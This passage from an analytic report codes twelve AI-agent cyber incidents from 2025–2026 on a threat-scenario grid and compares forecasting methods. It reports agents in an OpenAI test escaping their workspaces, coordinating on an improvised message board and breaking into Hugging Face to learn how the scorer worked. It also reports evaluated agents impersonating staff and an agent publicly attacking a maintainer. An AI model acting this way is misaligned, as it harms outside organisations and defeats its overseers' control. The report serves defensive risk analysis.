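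With so few incidents, small coding decisions can noticeably change the estimate. If the coders put two of the seven single incidents in the same combination, only five would remain single and the estimate would fall to 42%. The method also assumes that the next incident comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones. That assumption is doubtful because the share of reported attacks in which AI did attack work rose from zero in 2024 to 45% in 2026, so the true chance of a new combination may be higher.

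### What to settle before coding

The analyst should write down the levels, the matching rules and the method for choosing incidents before anyone codes a case. Otherwise, the analyst could easily code a troublesome incident as H2 instead of H3 because H2 is in the working set. If a case shows that a level needs a better definition, the analyst can revise the definition but should then test it on different incidents.

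Two people should code each incident separately, without seeing each other's answers or the working set. Kumar and colleagues didn't report how well the two reviewers of their registry agreed, because the second could see the existing labels. *The CASE Framework* (2026) sets a better standard, which is to report agreement before anyone settles the differences.

The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

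κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each coder rates the user as criminal in nine of 12 incidents and benign in three. They would agree by chance in 62.5% of cases (0.75² + 0.25²). If they agree on ten, or 83%, kappa is only 0.56.

Agreement between coders varies a lot with the question. Wang and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.85 when deciding which of 50 incidents belonged in their study. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated ten incidents, and their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement. The example grid makes disagreement more likely because an exact match requires the correct level for all four drivers. If two coders agree on each driver 90% of the time, independently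 of the other drivers, they will agree on all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

Finally, the incidents have to be new to whoever wrote the scenarios. The MIT team had a similar problem when they improved a language model's instructions by studying its mistakes on the same ten incidents they used to test it. The model then did as well as the experts, but the team acknowledges that they need other incidents to confirm the result. For threat scenarios, the date that matters is when an incident was first publicly reported, not when a database added it, because databases often add old cases. For example, the AI Incident Database added an incident in summer 2026 that is dated 2020.

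The example grid can't fully meet this requirement with incidents from 2025 and 2026, because many were public before its levels and rules existed. Testing it on them can reveal incidents that don't fit, but a good result wouldn't show that the grid can be used to anticipate new ones. A team that finalizes its scenarios now could soon test them properly. In 2026, Miessler's list gained about seven or eight attacks a month in which AI carried out attack work, so 12 new ones should appear within two months, and 120 within about a year and a half.

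## How the methods fare on twelve recorded incidents

This is a rough first trial of the example grid and the alternative methods on twelve incidents from 2025 and 2026. It falls well short of a fair test because the incidents are well-known cases picked by hand rather than at random, and a single coder assigned the levels for this comparison, with hindsight. "Unknown" means that the accounts named below aren't enough to determine the level.

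| Incident | What happened | T | L | I | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude Code (2025) | A criminal stole data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it | T3 | L4 | I3 | Unknown |
| GTG-1002 (2025) | State hackers tried to spy on about 30 organisations | T3 | L3 or L4 | I4 | Unknown |
| Mexican government breach (2025–26) | A hacker took data from government agencies | T3 | L4 | I3 | Unknown |
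| Matplotlib (February 2026) | An agent published a personal attack on a volunteer after the rejection of its code | T4 | Unknown | Unknown | No level fits |
| RubyGems (May–June 2026) | Agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with packages | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hugging Face (July 2026) | Agents in an OpenAI test broke into another company | T2 | L4 | I1 | H3 |
| DeepSeek-driven attacks (May 2026) | Login requirements stopped an agent's attacks on Chinese servers | T3 | L2 to L4 | I3 | H2 |
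| $5,000 campaign | A campaign costing roughly $5,000 targeted the websites of over 100 companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| CyberStrikeAI (October 2026) | A system of 44 agents probed at least 19 organisations, most of them in Japan | T3 | L2 to L4 | I3 or I4 | H1 or H2 |
| "exploit_agent" (November 2026) | An automated system attacked French websites | T3 | L2 to L4 | I3 or I4 | H1 |
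| Trajectory Labs (October 2026) | Agents under evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff | T2 to T4 | Unknown | I1 | Unknown |
| Binance (October 2026) | Thieves took about $6.3 billion in an operation that included hijacking an AI tool | Unknown | Unknown | I1 | Unknown |

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a flaw in a program and has to produce a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters it applies to customers to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in isolated workspaces. They could write and run programs and fetch software packages from an internal service, but they weren't supposed to reach the internet or one another.

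Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

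According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had a way to produce the answers themselves, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to get around. Early accounts instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* compared it to breaking into the place that holds the answer key.

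The agents reached the internet on 8 July and had broken into Hugging Face by 11 July. They exploited flaws in the company's data processing and used passwords that its users had accidentally left in public. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator control in several parts of the network. They took four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with public models and datasets.

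Several people noticed something before anyone understood what was happening.

| Date | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know how significant the board was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run needn't stop |
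| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion | Hugging Face removed the intruder, contacted law enforcement and went public on 16 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the intrusion | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
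| 19 July | An alarm went off about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated and stopped the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files | It asked Hugging Face to cancel them |

Hugging Face had already cancelled some of those passwords because the intruder had used them. OpenAI discovered from these cancellations that it was itself the intruder (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). By then, according to The Decoder, Hugging Face had gone to the FBI.

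Tool access is coded T2 because the coding rule ignores access that agents gain later. Until early July the agents also shared a login for the package service, so a coder who applied the rule literally could code the May and June activity as T4. OpenAI withdrew that login from new runs before the July attack.

Latency is L4 because OpenAI was both the user and the provider, so strictly speaking nobody independent of the user and the target was watching. The level is the same if OpenAI's security staff count as independent of its testers, since their latency was 12 days from the agents' first contact with the internet, or nine from the break-in. Hugging Face's own detection counts as hardening, and the company had monitoring and network barriers, so H3 fits.

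User intent is I1, since OpenAI wanted a measurement and did not intend to attack Hugging Face. A stricter coder might choose I2, because staff had let one run continue after an alarm and restarted the tests two days after finding a serious compromise. If that coder also accepted OpenAI's description of the target as "hardened" and chose H4, the incident would become T2-L4-I2-H4, which is in the working set of 18. Coders who knew this could be biased toward I2 and H4 because those codes would produce a hit.

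### Coding the other eleven

The three oldest attacks are fairly easy to code, except for the hardening of their targets. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including health-care providers and emergency services. A month without interruption means L4. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. That suggests L3 or L4, depending on when the campaign began. In the Mexican case, Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that a hacker had worked with Claude for about a month and taken some 150 gigabytes of data. Each attack targeted many organisations, whose defences presumably varied, so a single hardening level would be a guess.

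The DeepSeek case has unusually good evidence because the attacker's agent leaked it. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the agent had started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed its operator's scripts, target lists and logs. The operator, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, had connected DeepSeek's model to an open-source agent framework and sent it orders over Telegram. In the session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent gave up on one product, compared ten others and picked one with 25,209 installations visible in China. It sampled about 100 of these and found three running a vulnerable version. The attack needed a form that worked without a login, and none of the targets had one.

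These targets fall between two levels but are closer to H2. They were missing important updates, so they weren't ordinary patched systems, but attackers couldn't reach the weakness, so they weren't H1 either. Unit 42 warns that the margin was narrow and that targets with weaker settings would have been open to attack.

The hacking system used against targets in Japan automated every step from finding targets to writing reports. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) quotes the security company TrendAI as saying the work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors", which points to H1 or H2. Nobody knows which AI models the attackers used, so it is unclear which provider might have stopped them.

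Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed "exploit_agent". *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the system watches for security updates to widely used software, works out what each update fixes, and attacks sites that haven't installed it. Victim data suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education sites. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google named no group or state, so intent could be I3 or I4. The targets are H1, although many may have been H2 until the update came out, since hardening can fall overnight without the owner doing anything.

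For these three attacks, latency is L2 to L4 rather than unknown. L1 is excluded because the agents acted without anyone approving each step. But exploit_agent uses both commercial models, whose providers might cut off its access, and models on the attackers' own machines, which no provider can shut off.

The matplotlib case fits worst. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts, rejected an agent's contribution, the agent researched him and published an attack on him under its own persona. According to AI Investigations, a public collection of case files, nobody has reliably identified who deployed the agent, and its autonomy is in dispute. The agent had accounts it could post from, so it was at T4. But the target was the maintainer's reputation, which no level from "exposed known weakness" to "specially defended" describes.

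The remaining four are mostly blank. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates the RubyGems incident to 5 May to 18 June, but those dates don't settle any driver. The cost and number of targets of the $5,000 campaign don't settle any either. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, during another organisation's alignment evaluation, in which agents got no private data. Reading alone wouldn't have let the agents impersonate staff, which rules out T1.

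The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, The Record reported in November 2026. Futurism's account of the exchange's own investigation describes months of preparation, sham job interviews and a hijacked AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own. User intent is therefore I1, even though the hijackers apparently worked for a government.

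### The four questions

Hugging Face is the only incident for which coders can assign every level. Of the 48 cells in the table, 21 have a single level, eight have a range, 18 are unknown, and one has no level that fits. Tool access has a single level in eight incidents and user intent in seven, but latency and hardening have one in only three each. Much of the difficulty arises because the records describe what attackers did in far more detail than who could have stopped them. However, Matplotlib and the DeepSeek targets point to faults in the hardening levels themselves.

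Eight of the twelve incidents have combinations that pass the consistency check, Rules A and B, whatever their unknown levels turn out to be. Three could pass or fail depending on those levels, and the matplotlib incident doesn't fit in the grid. Coverage is therefore between 67% and 92%. Random deletions would have kept about 82%, so the result gives no reason to think the two rules do better than chance.

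None of the six incidents with a clearly malicious user contradicts Rule A, under which attackers avoid setups where someone independent approves each action. This is weak evidence for the rule, because an attack that a reviewer blocked would rarely become a recorded incident. The Binance theft could contradict Rule B. If the hijacked tool could only read, and the exchange's defences were exceptional, the theft would be a T1-H4 case, which is supposed to be harmless under Rule B.

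Rule C, on isolated workspaces, fails because the Hugging Face incident contradicts it. Adding the rule reduces the incidents sure to survive from eight to six, because the Trajectory Labs agents may also have started at T2. The 28 combinations that the rule removed should therefore go back into the grid.

None of the twelve incidents is a confirmed match for any of the 18 combinations in the working set. Six are definite misses, and the other six would match only if their unknown levels turned out to be the right ones. These counts overstate how poorly the set did, because a partly coded incident can be confirmed as a miss but never as a match. Only the Hugging Face incident had enough information that it could have been confirmed as a match, and a random set of 18 combinations would have missed it more than nine times out of ten.

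No written scenario has a confirmed match among the incidents, so none can be compared with actual events. The most promising candidate is T4-L2-I1-H3, the honest user's agent inside a well-monitored company, which resembles the Binance incident. Whether it matches depends on what the tool could access and who could have switched it off.

### What SaferAI's scenarios, attack trees and STPA would have included

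The other methods need a looser rule, because they don't use the four drivers. In the table below, one of SaferAI's nine scenarios includes an incident if its kind of attacker and its harm broadly match the incident's. An attack tree includes an incident if a competent analyst working for the target would probably have drawn the route. STPA includes it if the agent's operator would probably have found the unsafe action that allowed it.

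| Incident | Grid, Rules A and B | Working set of 18 | SaferAI's nine | Attack tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GTG-1002 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mexico | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Matplotlib | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| RubyGems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes | No |
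| $5,000 campaign | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| CyberStrikeAI | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No |
| exploit_agent | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Trajectory Labs | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes |
| Binance | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Hits / misses / unknown** | **8 / 1 / 3** | **0 / 6 / 6** | **2 / 5 / 5** | **8 / 1 / 3** | **3 / 6 / 3** |

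SaferAI's scenarios match two of the incidents, one of data theft with extortion and one of espionage by a top state group. The details differ in both cases. The extortion scenario starts with purchased passwords, and the espionage scenario relies on malware that changes its form, whereas GTG-1002 mostly used standard tools. Both incidents also became public in 2025, the year the study came out, so the matches are weak evidence of foresight. The DeepSeek, CyberStrikeAI and exploit_agent incidents resemble the two scenarios in which criminals enter through an internet-facing program, but those scenarios end in ransomware, and it isn't clear what these attackers ultimately wanted.

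The Mexican breach, in which a hacker with an AI subscription stole a government's data, is a more instructive miss. The study has a scenario with government targets, but only with the most capable states as attackers. Its team had removed pairings of weaker attackers and difficult targets as unrealistic.

Attack trees do well partly because the standard is generous. Nobody drew these trees before the incidents, and it is easy to believe afterwards that a good analyst would have included an unpatched server. Their success on the Hugging Face incident is more interesting because the user intended no harm. A target's tree doesn't depend on who is attacking or why. SANS Internet Storm Center called the techniques mundane, and Hugging Face's tree for "steal our private data" could well have had branches for leaked passwords and a malicious dataset. OpenAI would have had no reason to draw such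 a tree, because nobody there had the goal at the top of it.

STPA shows the reverse pattern. It misses the six incidents with a clearly malicious user, because a defender has no control over the attacker's agent. It would have helped OpenAI. The method almost mechanically produces unsafe actions such as "the on-call responder doesn't stop the run when agents leave their workspaces." Asking why that might happen would have revealed the missing feedback between the people who saw the message board and those who could act on it. STPA probably wouldn't have predicted the board itself, because it wasn't part of the intended system.

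The method might also have caught a problem on the defenders' side. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines. In STPA's terms, refusing such a request is right when it comes from an attacker but unsafe when it comes from a victim who needs help.

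Either an attack tree or STPA would have included nine of the twelve incidents, and it is unknown whether they would have included the other three. That is the best result in the table, but it doesn't show that either method is better than the working set. The working set's 18 combinations were fixed in advance, whereas an analyst could expand the trees and diagrams to fit whatever had happened.

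### Why the working set missed

Six of the twelve incidents fall in one region of the grid, where the agent has open network access, a criminal or state user, and no outside approval (T3, L2 to L4, I3 or I4). This region contains 24 of the 210 combinations left by Rules A and B and fills two of the 18 places in the working set, which is 11% in both cases. Its share of the working set therefore matches its share of the remaining combinations but is far below its 50% share of the incidents.

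Both of those places are also at L2, where someone can stop the agent within an hour. The pairs method left out the regional hospital, T3-L3-I3-H2, which could turn out to match the DeepSeek attacks exactly. A workshop that just wrote down the obvious criminal attack would have come closer than the pairs method.

A team could fix this by adding the eight combinations with T3, L3 or L4, I3 or I4, and H1 or H2, for a total of 26 scenarios. Because these twelve incidents suggested the change, the team couldn't count better coverage of them as an improvement. The recorded incidents may also be more concentrated than incidents in general, because security companies and AI providers look for criminals and spies and find fewer honest users whose agents misbehave. Cable and colleagues, for instance, found signs of agents getting around restrictions as early as March 2026, at least two months before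 the earliest such incident then known.

The Hugging Face miss has other causes. The grid describes one agent at a time, but in this incident the agents shared passwords and techniques, and together they could reach much more than any one of them could alone. The grid also leaves out the instructions and safeguards around the model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the setup it uses for its public coding product could cut the rate of such attacks to less than 1% of the original. Two agents both rated T2-L4-I1-H3 could therefore differ a hundredfold in how likely they are to attack.

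### A driver for who directs the agent

The Hugging Face, Trajectory Labs and Binance incidents all involve a benign user, and the grid does little to distinguish them. An outsider took over the tool at Binance, but no outsider appears to have been involved in the other two cases. A fifth driver could record whether the user, an outsider or the agent itself directs the harmful actions.

This driver can be coded for nine of the twelve incidents, so it is easier to apply than any of the original four. The user directed six (the extortion, GTG-1002, Mexico, DeepSeek, CyberStrikeAI and exploit_agent), an outsider directed one (Binance), and the agents themselves directed two (Hugging Face and Trajectory Labs). Who directed the other three is unknown.

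| | Four drivers | With direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 256 | 768 |
| Pairs of levels to judge | 96 | 144 |
| Combinations left by Rules A and B | 210 | 630 |
| Incidents sure to survive | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Incidents with every level known | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Chance that a random set of 18 matches a given incident | 8.6% | 2.9% |

The new driver doesn't improve coverage, and it makes exact matches rarer, but it gives the analyst a better idea of what to do next. All six user-directed incidents suit an attack tree rather than STPA. When an outsider directs the agent, the analyst needs a tree that starts with the agent's own inputs, like the one for the booking service. When nobody directs it, the analyst should start with STPA.

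Much of the larger grid is of little use, because a criminal's agent usually does what the criminal wants. An analyst could set aside the pairs that combine a criminal or state user with an outsider or a self-directed agent, which would reduce the 630 combinations to 450. These pairs should get a "K" for far-fetched, not an X. The DeepSeek agent seriously harmed its own operator by exposing his files, and exploit_agent's tools included a script that deleted rival attackers' software from servers that both it and the rivals had broken into. Criminals could presumably hijack one another's agents as well.

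The working set would grow less than the grid. Its eight scenarios with criminal or state users could stay as they are, and each of the ten with a benign or reckless user would need three versions. The total would be 38.

A serious objection to this driver is that it records an event, not a condition. The grid treats an escape as part of the story, so it should treat a hijacking the same way. The driver can also be impossible to code. AI Investigations notes that investigators rarely know at the outset whether an agent acted, was used or was attacked, and in the matplotlib case this is still unknown.

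Starting conditions could serve some of the same purposes as the direction driver. For hijacking, the obvious condition is exposure to untrusted input, as in Meta's rule. For self-directed harm, it may be the nature of the task. In OpenAI's data, agents were more likely to join the message board when they had longer to work, and most of the tasks they discussed there had never been solved. A developer can determine in advance whether an agent can finish its job by permitted means, and what happens if it can't. These two conditions would be more useful to a team that designs agents, while the direction driver would be more useful to one that sorts incidents or assigns work to analysts.

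### A driver for how much of the attack runs unaided

The incidents also differ in how much the attacker left to the agent. In Mexico, the hacker kept prompting Claude over about a month. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work for GTG-1002, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Unit 42 recovered no instructions to the DeepSeek agent after the initial task, and Google believes that exploit_agent ran without a person at any stage. Adding this difference to the grid as two levels, "a person steers" and "runs unaided", would double the number of combinations again, to 1,536 if the grid already included direction.

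The case for this driver is about scale. TrendAI's researchers say the change is the ability to try thousands of entry points at once. That would raise the number of attempts in the earlier calculation of successful attacks per year, and in the grid, that number depends mainly on intent.

It is much less clear that running unaided makes each attempt more dangerous. The DeepSeek operator also attacked by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems, while his agent did not get into any. The comparison is imperfect because the manual attacks used different flaws and had different targets from the agent's. At Hugging Face, by contrast, agents that also ran unaided carried out one of the deepest intrusions in the table.

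The most obvious difference between those two cases is the model. An unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent carried out most of OpenAI's intrusion, while the Zhuhai operator was renting DeepSeek. Leaving capability out of the grid works for planning around one agent, but not for comparing twelve incidents with different agents. Adding delegation before capability could lead analysts to attribute the effects of an agent's skill to its independence. Anyone repeating this exercise should record the model first, where it is known, and add the delegation driver only if it still separates the remaining incidents.
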